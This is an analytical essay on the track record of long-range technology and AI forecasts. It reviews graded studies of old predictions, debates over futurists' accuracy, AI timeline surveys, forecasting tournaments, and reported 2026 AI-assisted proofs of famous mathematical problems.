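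Cautious estimates like Drexler's are not enough when the theory or the model might be wrong, as Ord and colleagues point out. The correction for this possibility is small when the estimate is not extreme. If Carlsmith's argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case is 10%, his estimate rises from 5% to 6%.

### The "if" that disappears

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks that people spend too much effort on such scenarios. His *If and Then* (2007) criticised both supporters and opponents of using nanotechnology to enhance human beings. A typical argument begins with a condition, such as "if molecular manufacturing is possible", and moves on to consequences that seem to need attention now. People then debate the consequences and forget the condition. *Against nanoethics*, Richard Jones's account on Soft Machines of a talk by Nordmann, quotes the warning that ethical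 concern is "a scarce resource" that people should not waste on incredible futures.

The mistake is to treat a conditional forecast as an unconditional one. If a technology has a 5% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 60% chance of causing serious harm if it does, the chance of serious harm by that route is 3%. A long debate about whether the 60% should be 50% or 70% can easily leave people thinking that harm is more likely than not.

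The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to this kind of criticism in *Ethics, speculation, and values* (2008). She argued that avoiding speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. A very unlikely outcome can also be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can reveal values and questions that people would otherwise overlook.

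Nordmann is right about the missing condition, but writers can easily fix this by stating its probability every time. His point about scarce attention is harder to answer, because a 3% risk in 2050 does compete for attention with problems that are hurting people today. Roache's best answer is that if ethicists wait until a technology is no longer speculative, companies may already have built it and made it hard to change.

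### What nobody can know in advance

The philosopher Karl Popper raised a more basic objection in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects human history. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, since anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

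Popper's objection is a serious problem for forecasts that depend on one unknown idea. Byrnes can't describe the brain-like algorithm he expects, so he has very little to go on when he says how many years it will take to find. But the objection applies only to the content of a discovery. AI Impacts could estimate how often mathematicians solve famous conjectures without knowing any of the proofs, and Tsiolkovsky could work out which fuels would reach orbit without inventing the pumps. Popper also accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. His objection therefore weakens predictions of dates far more than claims about what is possible.

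### Probabilities as a basis for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that people may forecast AI catastrophes as an academic exercise, but don't want governments to rely on the results. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, as insurers do, or with a reliable model, as astronomers do when they track an asteroid. They find neither for AI catastrophe, so forecasters are left with personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think that allowing for model error, as Ord and colleagues recommend, makes the problem worse, because no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong.

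A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of very small risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one in a million risk ten thousandfold. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from Brier scores which forecaster is better. It would take that many partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough, but that is still far more than anyone could answer.

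Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), also rejects superintelligence as a starting point for policy. They consider the concept incoherent as usually described, because intelligence has no single scale and what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They see no useful sense in which an AI could be more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. Genewein and colleagues' definition avoids the charge of incoherence by limiting the human experts to 2010 technology, but a system that met it might therefore have no advantage over experts with modern AI.

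Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If AI clearly did better at either task, that would count against their claim that people already perform close to the limit at both.

Critics have disputed other steps. *AI is not normal technology* objects that a technology can spread gradually and still be unlike earlier ones. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. As with AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, but NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to act on rough probabilities.

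A reader of the 2024 essay made the related point that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI would increase it. They answer that the burden of proof is unequal, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a guess doesn't meet that standard. This is their best argument, and it doesn't depend on whether the risk is high or low. But it is about what governments may do, so it doesn't show that the risk is low.

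They propose favoring policies that help in either case, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and research on risks. Few people on the other side would object to these. But Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend cautiously promoting competition and open releases of AI models, which they concede could make a superintelligence harder to control. No policy on open releases is safe under both views, so a government that has to choose one relies on at least an implicit judgment of how likely superintelligence is.

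## How well long-range technology forecasts have done

To find out how often long-range technology forecasts come true, someone has to grade a whole set of old forecasts, good and bad, after their dates have passed. Individual successes, such as Tsiolkovsky's rockets, don't show this, and neither do the many embarrassing failures. Researchers have graded whole sets only a few times. The success rates they found range from 14% to 76%, partly because they used very different grading rules.

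### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes their scale: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for one that was plainly wrong, and 5 for "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

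About 45% of the forecasts were right. The best included cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field.

Albright left it to the experts to interpret vague forecasts. They mostly agreed about clear ones, such as the satellite broadcasts, but disagreed about ones like "new techniques for keeping physically fit". The cut-off made it harder for disputed forecasts to pass. If seven experts gave a 2 and the eighth gave a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed.

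Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser took this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the 100 innovations to happen, though he also considered a milder reading. He based his conclusion on a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted bets at anything from 1:5 to 5:1. Odds of 5:1 correspond to a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that. If they had given every innovation 90%, their average Brier score would have been 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

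### Why one study found 14% and another 76%

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also graded forecasts on their timing. An event could miss the predicted year by up to 30% of the forecast's time horizon, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2010 had to happen between 2004 and 2016. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though they were allowed a larger error.

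Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while forecasts from experts were the most likely to come true at some point. Events were equally likely to happen earlier or later than predicted.

The researchers also recorded how much interpretation each forecast needed before anyone could grade it. Forecasts in government documents needed the most interpretation but succeeded about as often as others. The study grew out of work that Carie Mullins, one of its researchers, did for the US Defense Department. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), Mullins warned in a 2012 report against forecasts that lack dates,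 metrics and testable events.

The most favourable result comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), two officials at the US Army Research Laboratory. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, they collected predictions about land warfare in 2020 from five sources, mostly from the 1990s, including a thriller by an army intelligence officer. They left out statements too vague to grade, such as "growing role of information", and reworded the rest. They changed predictions that a technology might exist by 2020 if research went well to plain statements that it would.

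Ten senior Army scientists then graded the 81 statements on a scale from 0 to 1. A technology scored 1 if, by 2020, anyone in any advanced country had built and qualified a complete system, put one on sale, or used one, even experimentally. The average grade was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and other information technology averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

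| Study | What counted as success | How it handled vague forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | Average grade of 2 or lower from eight experts | The experts interpreted them | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Event close to the predicted year | The researchers interpreted them and recorded how much interpretation they needed | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | Technology ready by 2020 | The researchers dropped the vaguest and reworded others | 76% (average grade) |

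Kott and Perconti set a latest date for each technology to arrive, but no earliest date. A technology predicted in 1996 for 2020 got full marks even if it was ready in 2001, whereas Fye and colleagues would have required it to arrive between about 2013 and 2027. Some forecasts were also quite safe. One source predicted in 1999 that drones would carry laser designators, which mark targets for guided weapons, and the US Air Force fitted some to its Predator drones that same year. The list also contains contradictory predictions, so one side was almost bound to get credit. For example, one source expected no laser weapons on ground vehicles or aircraft, while two others expected an aircraft with a laser that could destroy other aircraft.

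Their test also didn't measure whether anyone wanted the technology. They left this out deliberately, because armies often wait for a war before they buy new weapons. *Futurism's Track Record* similarly warns against assuming that a technology will make commercial sense because a prototype works. The 76% therefore mainly measures how well the forecasters predicted what people could build by 2020, rather than what they would use.

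The result still has some value, since the forecasts were 20 to 30 years old and most of them got the general direction of change right. But Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that the forecasters had missed, which they call a profound limitation. Even if every forecast came true, an army could still lose to a weapon that nobody had forecast.

### What old forecasts leave out

Muehlhauser had hoped to learn from such records how far Open Philanthropy, his employer, could rely on long-range forecasts when making grants. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that they teach very little, for seven reasons:

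1. Many forecasts are too imprecise to grade.
2. Even for a precise forecast, the data needed to check it may be missing or unreliable.
3. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities.
4. There is usually no simple method to compare them with, so nobody knows how hard the forecasts were.
5. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, often because nobody planned to check.
6. The studies cannot show which factors made some forecasts better than others.
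7. Past forecasts may be too different from the ones people need today.

Muehlhauser's examples of imprecise forecasts include two from 1964. One was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. The other was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Depending on how that phrase is read, it might describe a program that can only pass IQ tests, a chess computer, or no machine that existed in 2000.

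A precise forecast is much easier to check. One from 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the measured value was about 370. The size of the error is clear, though someone still has to decide whether the forecast was close enough.

The missing comparison is probably the most serious of the seven problems. A success rate of 76% would be impressive if well-informed people at the time had expected 40% of the predictions to come true, and poor if they had expected 90%. Kott and Perconti mention one small study that allows a rough comparison. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine of 18 scenarios for mental health care would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Someone flipping coins would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

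Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up study of long-range forecasts from Mullins, published in 2018, but found it hard to learn from because it had some of the same problems. He thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research came closest to avoiding these problems, because Tetlock had asked precise questions and recorded the probabilities people gave. In 2019, most of the longest-range forecasts Tetlock had collected had not yet come due.

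### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and carry out at least one test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people and added 40 about whether countries would break up or their borders change. The last forecast period ended in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the scores in 2023 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

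They compared experts on each topic with well-educated people from other fields. Four of the 13 people in 1988 counted as proliferation experts. Of the 34 in 1997, 11 counted as proliferation experts and nine as border experts. They also scored two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every country the base rate for the period, which gives the rule an unfair advantage because nobody knew in 1988 how many countries would go nuclear. The table shows the average Brier scores, where lower is better.

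| | No change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all three periods, the proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. Over 25 years, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to the rest, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Expertise made no real difference on borders, where the experts averaged 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092.

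This is the best evidence so far that some people can forecast 25 years ahead, but there isn't much of it. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea went nuclear. Pakistan and North Korea count twice because Tetlock asked about them in both years, and each event also counts at more than one horizon. The statistical test treats these results as separate observations, so the experts' lead is less certain than the test suggests. The experts also gave Iran a 52% chance of going nuclear within 25 years, which it had not done by 2022. They would still have led if Iran had gone nuclear, and would have kept a smaller lead if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had done so too.

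The participants also had trouble adding up risk over time. If the chance of an event is f in each period and the periods are independent, its chance over T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 10% chance in five years becomes 19% in ten years and 41% in 25. Most participants who started at 10% or more raised their estimates by less than this, and the proliferation experts came closest. The formula assumes that the risk is constant, but forecasters who expect it to fall should have a reason.

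Tetlock also asked the 1997 group about nuclear war. The proliferation experts put the chance of one within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. There was no war, so the experts scored better. But even if the true risk had been 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of avoiding one for 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues admit that nobody can tell from a single run of history whether the experts were right about the risk or the world was lucky.

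### Why the questions were about slow changes with known causes

Tetlock and colleagues chose questions on which forecasters had a reasonable chance of success. Some sceptics thought long-range political forecasting was impossible, so finding any topic where it worked would be informative. The team avoided questions that were too hard, such as who will be president of the United States in 25 years, or too easy, such as whether Iceland will build a nuclear bomb. They chose conditions that change in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years and whose causes researchers had studied. They compare this to how a structural engineer can't predict the day a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how the risk rises with the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations.

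Nuclear proliferation suits this approach better than border changes do. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, discusses the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps most when causes are fairly regular but not obvious. To build a bomb, a country needs certain materials and skills, and a reason to want one. According to Tetlock and colleagues, a handful of questions may be enough to reproduce the experts' forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, whether allies could reassure it, and whether pressure or aid could make it stop. Border changes have too many different causes for such a short list, so someone who understands secession in Canada may know little about it in Sudan.

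In 1988 the atomic bomb was more than 40 years old and several countries had built one. The experts forecasting who would build one next therefore knew which steps were necessary and could look for signs of them. Nobody has a complete list of the necessary steps for an unbuilt AI design, and there are no earlier builders to learn from. Tetlock's results therefore give little reason to trust anyone's date for the first superintelligence. They would be more relevant after it is built, when people might ask which companies or countries would build the second and third.

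Whole brain emulation is better understood than some other unbuilt designs because it at least has a list of components, and an expert can track the price of mapping a neuron much as a proliferation expert tracks a uranium plant. But nobody knows whether the list is complete, as the worm's neuropeptides showed.

### Two verdicts on the futurists

Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* defends the record of people who made bold predictions about technology. He wanted forecasters who were not famous for having been right, so he chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The consultancy Arb Research searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and sorted them into three groups: right, wrong, and ambiguous or near miss. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead. Its last column, which Karnofsky doesn't use,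 counts ambiguous predictions and near misses as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's success rate | Rate with the third group as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens, but he also expected cars that hover a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov's predictions, less so by Clarke's, and not at all by Heinlein's, since only one of Heinlein's 17 difficult predictions was right. Karnofsky concluded that the three had done about as well as one might expect of thoughtful people making a casual attempt, and that today's more careful AI forecasts deserve to be taken seriously.

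The programmer Dan Luu reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). Luu went through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others made predictions that were too vague or too far ahead for Luu to score.

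The two reviews mostly cover different people, which accounts for some of the gap. Karnofsky also leaves near misses out of his percentages, while Luu counts them as wrong and leaves out only ambiguous predictions. This difference can't explain much of the gap. As the last column of the table shows, Asimov would still have 35% under Luu's method even if every prediction in the third group was a near miss.

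Arb and Luu differ more over what counts as a prediction. Arb gave full marks to a statement that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Luu would not have graded it, because nothing could prove it false. Luu would also have marked several of Arb's other successes as wrong on a strict reading. Both policies are defensible, but only Luu's gives a score that readers can compare with the record of someone who makes precise predictions.

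Kurzweil is the only futurist whom both Luu and Karnofsky judge. Luu put his accuracy at 7%, using the same list of predictions that a supporter had scored at 86%. Karnofsky relied on two studies in which volunteers rated predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999. For the predictions about 2009, about as many ratings were true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For those about 2019, false ratings outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky called the record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

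Luu objected that Karnofsky had counted votes rather than predictions. In the 2019 study, 12% of all votes were "true", but volunteers could skip predictions, so some got more votes than others. Luu averaged the votes for each prediction and found that only 3 of the 105 were "true". The correction is fair, though averaging has its own bias, because a prediction lands at either extreme only if its votes are almost unanimous. The share rated plainly false also fell, from 52% of votes to 30% of predictions, but Kurzweil's record looks poor by either method.

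Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same rules. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, had a language model find and grade the predictions in one Asimov article, using much the same scale as Arb. The model agreed with Arb's grades on seven of the ten predictions both had found, and generally graded more harshly. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a difference of a few percentage points between two reviews may not mean much.

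Karnofsky and Luu also asked different questions. Karnofsky asked whether people can make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of coming true, and a 40% success rate is enough to show that they can. He accepts that many past forecasters were overconfident but treats that as a separate fault. Luu asked whose methods deserve trust, and noticed that Kurzweil's successes were mostly safe predictions, such as that there would be no great economic collapse, while his bold ones failed. A success rate of 7% or even 40% across safe and bold predictions together is not much help in deciding whether to believe a bold one.

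### What the successful forecasts had in common

Albright thought the computing forecasts succeeded because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967 and continued to. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but could not explain why from their data. Kott and Perconti's results fit the same pattern, so forecasts that continued an existing trend in computing have done well in several independent sets.

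But Kurzweil extended trends too. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. Luu points out that the real figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, with no sign of acceleration, and that much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil also expected computer performance to grow faster and faster, although chip engineers already expected its growth to slow. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would become cheap, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them.

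The forecasters Luu rated highly knew what was driving the trends. The programmer Steve Yegge, who worked at Amazon and later at Google, got about half of nine predictions right, and Microsoft's executives foresaw in the 1990s how the web browser would become a platform that could rival Windows. Luu picked these people from memory, so some may have been included because they guessed luckily. But Tetlock's proliferation experts had a similar advantage, and he did not choose them for their success.

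It is less clear that precise forecasts come true more often. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, which had exact terms, but he mostly bet against people who had made rash claims. The exact terms made it possible to score the bets, but did not make them safe. The 1964 forecast of "high-IQ machines" is too vague to count as either a success or a failure.

Forecasts of AI scaling can at least extend a trend in computing power. Forecasters of Byrnes's brain-like algorithm have neither a trend to extend nor a known list of steps, but they can still state precisely what the algorithm would have to do and by when, so that others can check the forecast later.

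## How well forecasts about AI have done

Researchers have been giving dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with human-level abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. Gaps of fifty years between two predictions were common.

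The most common prediction was that AI was about 20 years away, with 34 of the 95 predictions giving a date 16 to 25 years ahead. One explanation is that such a date makes the forecaster's work seem important, but the forecaster can retire before it passes. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and they followed much the same pattern. Forecasters do not seem to predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, as a joke has it. Armstrong and Sotala tested this and found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

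The paper's best-known finding, that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person arrived at a date, where one possible entry was "expert authority". Five people, including Kurzweil and Schmidhuber, were counted as both experts and non-experts because they had given reasons on one occasion and relied on their own authority on another. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data.

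Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' actual occupations:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, though some are very small. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, also shows a difference. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to work on it, so this doesn't show which group knows more. The correction also doesn't make the experts' forecasts reliable, because most of them must be badly wrong when their dates are fifty years apart.

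AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates for human-level AI roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. People who volunteer a prediction may have more exciting views than people who answer a survey. The same bias probably affects the reputation of early AI research. All six predictions in the dataset from before 1980 were for human-level AI in less than 30 years, and all six were wrong. But when Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed about ten times as many people in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

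### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts predictions by what they claim and how people reach them. A prediction may give a date, describe what would follow if something else happened, propose a plan that would produce AI, or identify a general property of AI or an obstacle to it. The forecaster may base it on a causal model, a trend, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument, or personal judgment, whether expert or not.

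Sorting predictions in this way helps a reader find the weak part. For example, a prediction that AI will arrive in the year when computers match the brain's speed seems to extend a trend, but it also depends on a personal judgment that speed is all AI needs. Armstrong and colleagues call work that only takes effort and money "grind", and they think people can predict it fairly well. "Insight", meaning an idea nobody has had yet, is much harder to predict. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, and saw no good way to estimate when anyone would prove it.

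The four organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop wrote in their proposal that they thought ten people could make a "significant advance" in a summer on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. The organisers included Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who designed IBM's first mass-produced computer.

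Armstrong and colleagues argue that the Dartmouth proposal's forecast of a "significant advance" in one summer would have seemed the most reliable available at the time. The organisers knew computers as well as anyone, had a good record of reducing complicated problems to simple models, and divided the work sensibly. Computers already did calculations that only highly skilled people could do, so understanding English, which any child can do, did not look harder. But Rochester's computer had about 9 kilobytes of memory, and the problems took decades. "Significant advance" is too vague to grade strictly, though few people would say the summer produced what the organisers had hoped.

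Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, attacked the field in *Alchemy and AI* (1965). He expected early successes to give way to unexpected difficulties, and thought the methods of the time would fail to handle ambiguous language and the importance of context. He was right about this for decades. But he also suggested that digital computers were near their limit and that intelligent machines would have to be non-digital. Digital computers have since gone far past that limit.

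A reader in 1965 who trusted the better-qualified side would have been wrong. Armstrong and colleagues recommend less certainty and more attention to the reasoning. That advice would have helped readers judge Dreyfus, whose specific objections were much better than his general conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues don't conclude that people should trust outsiders, who are usually mistaken, and two famous cases can't show how often either side is right.

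### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected probabilities on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The 169 participants were experts in these fields and superforecasters, people whose short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments had been unusually accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.

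The table shows the probabilities that the participants had given to what AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
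| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but they also gave each of these results less than a 50% chance. Fast progress in language models was behind all four results in the table, so they are not really separate tests. Anyone who failed to expect that progress was bound to do badly on all of them.

Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Over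 all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Their success therefore doesn't mean that extending a trend would have predicted the olympiad result.

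### Why a good record did not settle the long-range questions

The organisers had hoped to use the short-range questions to find out whose long-range forecasts to trust. If the most accurate forecasters on those questions had mostly agreed about long-range risks, that would have been useful evidence, but the correlations between short-range accuracy and views on those risks were all close to zero.

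The tournament's most important result for unbuilt designs is that a forecaster's record on elections or benchmarks gave no reason to prefer a high estimate of the risk to a low one. People often cite such records to defend forecasts about superintelligence. Tetlock's results over 25 years were more encouraging, but they came from questions about slow changes with known causes.

The finding is still provisional. Scores from 38 questions depend a lot on luck, which would hide a weak link between skill and belief. Even if accuracy were measured perfectly, researchers could not reliably distinguish a correlation below about 0.15 from zero with a sample of 169 people. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030, and a link may appear then.

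*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) found something similar in a survey about computers that might have experiences of their own. Participants also guessed how their peers would answer. Of about 50 correlations between the accuracy of those guesses and other answers, four were statistically significant, and none remained so after correcting for the number of tests. Predicting peers' answers is a different skill from predicting events, so this adds only a little to the tournament's result.

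### What the expert panel expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has collected forecasts every few weeks since June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AGI here means a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much to run as the human labour.

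Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Experts gave that an 80% chance, so their answers imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 and 50% only by the late 2050s.

The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, here the length of the software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Progress on this measure comes in jumps when companies release new models, so one jump doesn't prove that the forecasts for the year were far too low. But the result was already within half an hour of both forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left.

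The experts' short-range and long-range forecasts also fit poorly with each other. They expected the increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, about 1.2 doublings, within eight months. Reaching 8 hours takes another 1.2 doublings, but their median date for that was 2030. It seems more likely that many of them extended the trend for the near question and relied on general caution for the distant one than that they expected a sharp slowdown. The superforecasters' date for 8 hours was 2028, which fits their short-range forecast better.

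### The mathematics problems

In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

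The first two numbers almost exactly match the base rate. If solutions keep coming at the past rate of one in 25 years, the chance of another is 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by 2030. This base rate comes from a period when people did all the work. Some panellists who gave low estimates based their argument on this record, while most who gave high ones ignored it or thought AI had made it irrelevant.

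AI solved two of the remaining six within 15 months. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. Independent groups confirmed the proof the next day. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see even a weaker version proved in his lifetime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026).

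Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. By Armstrong and colleagues' standard, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the classic case of unpredictable insight. AI Impacts' base rate for proofs of famous conjectures, 1 in 170 a year, would have given a 7% chance of a proof in the 12 years after Armstrong and colleagues' paper.

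A single outcome can't refute a 10% forecast, so the spread of opinion is more informative here. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. The experts who gave the higher chances were closer, but a reader couldn't have used the tournament's results to identify them beforehand.

### How the wording moves the date

Some panellists gave low probabilities because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, which they thought made 2027 and even 2030 nearly impossible. But the panel's question requires only a credible report from the institute that a solution exists, not a prize. If people found the solution with AI's help, most of a group of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted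 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether Alpöge should get the money. That decision need not affect how the panel's forecasts are scored.

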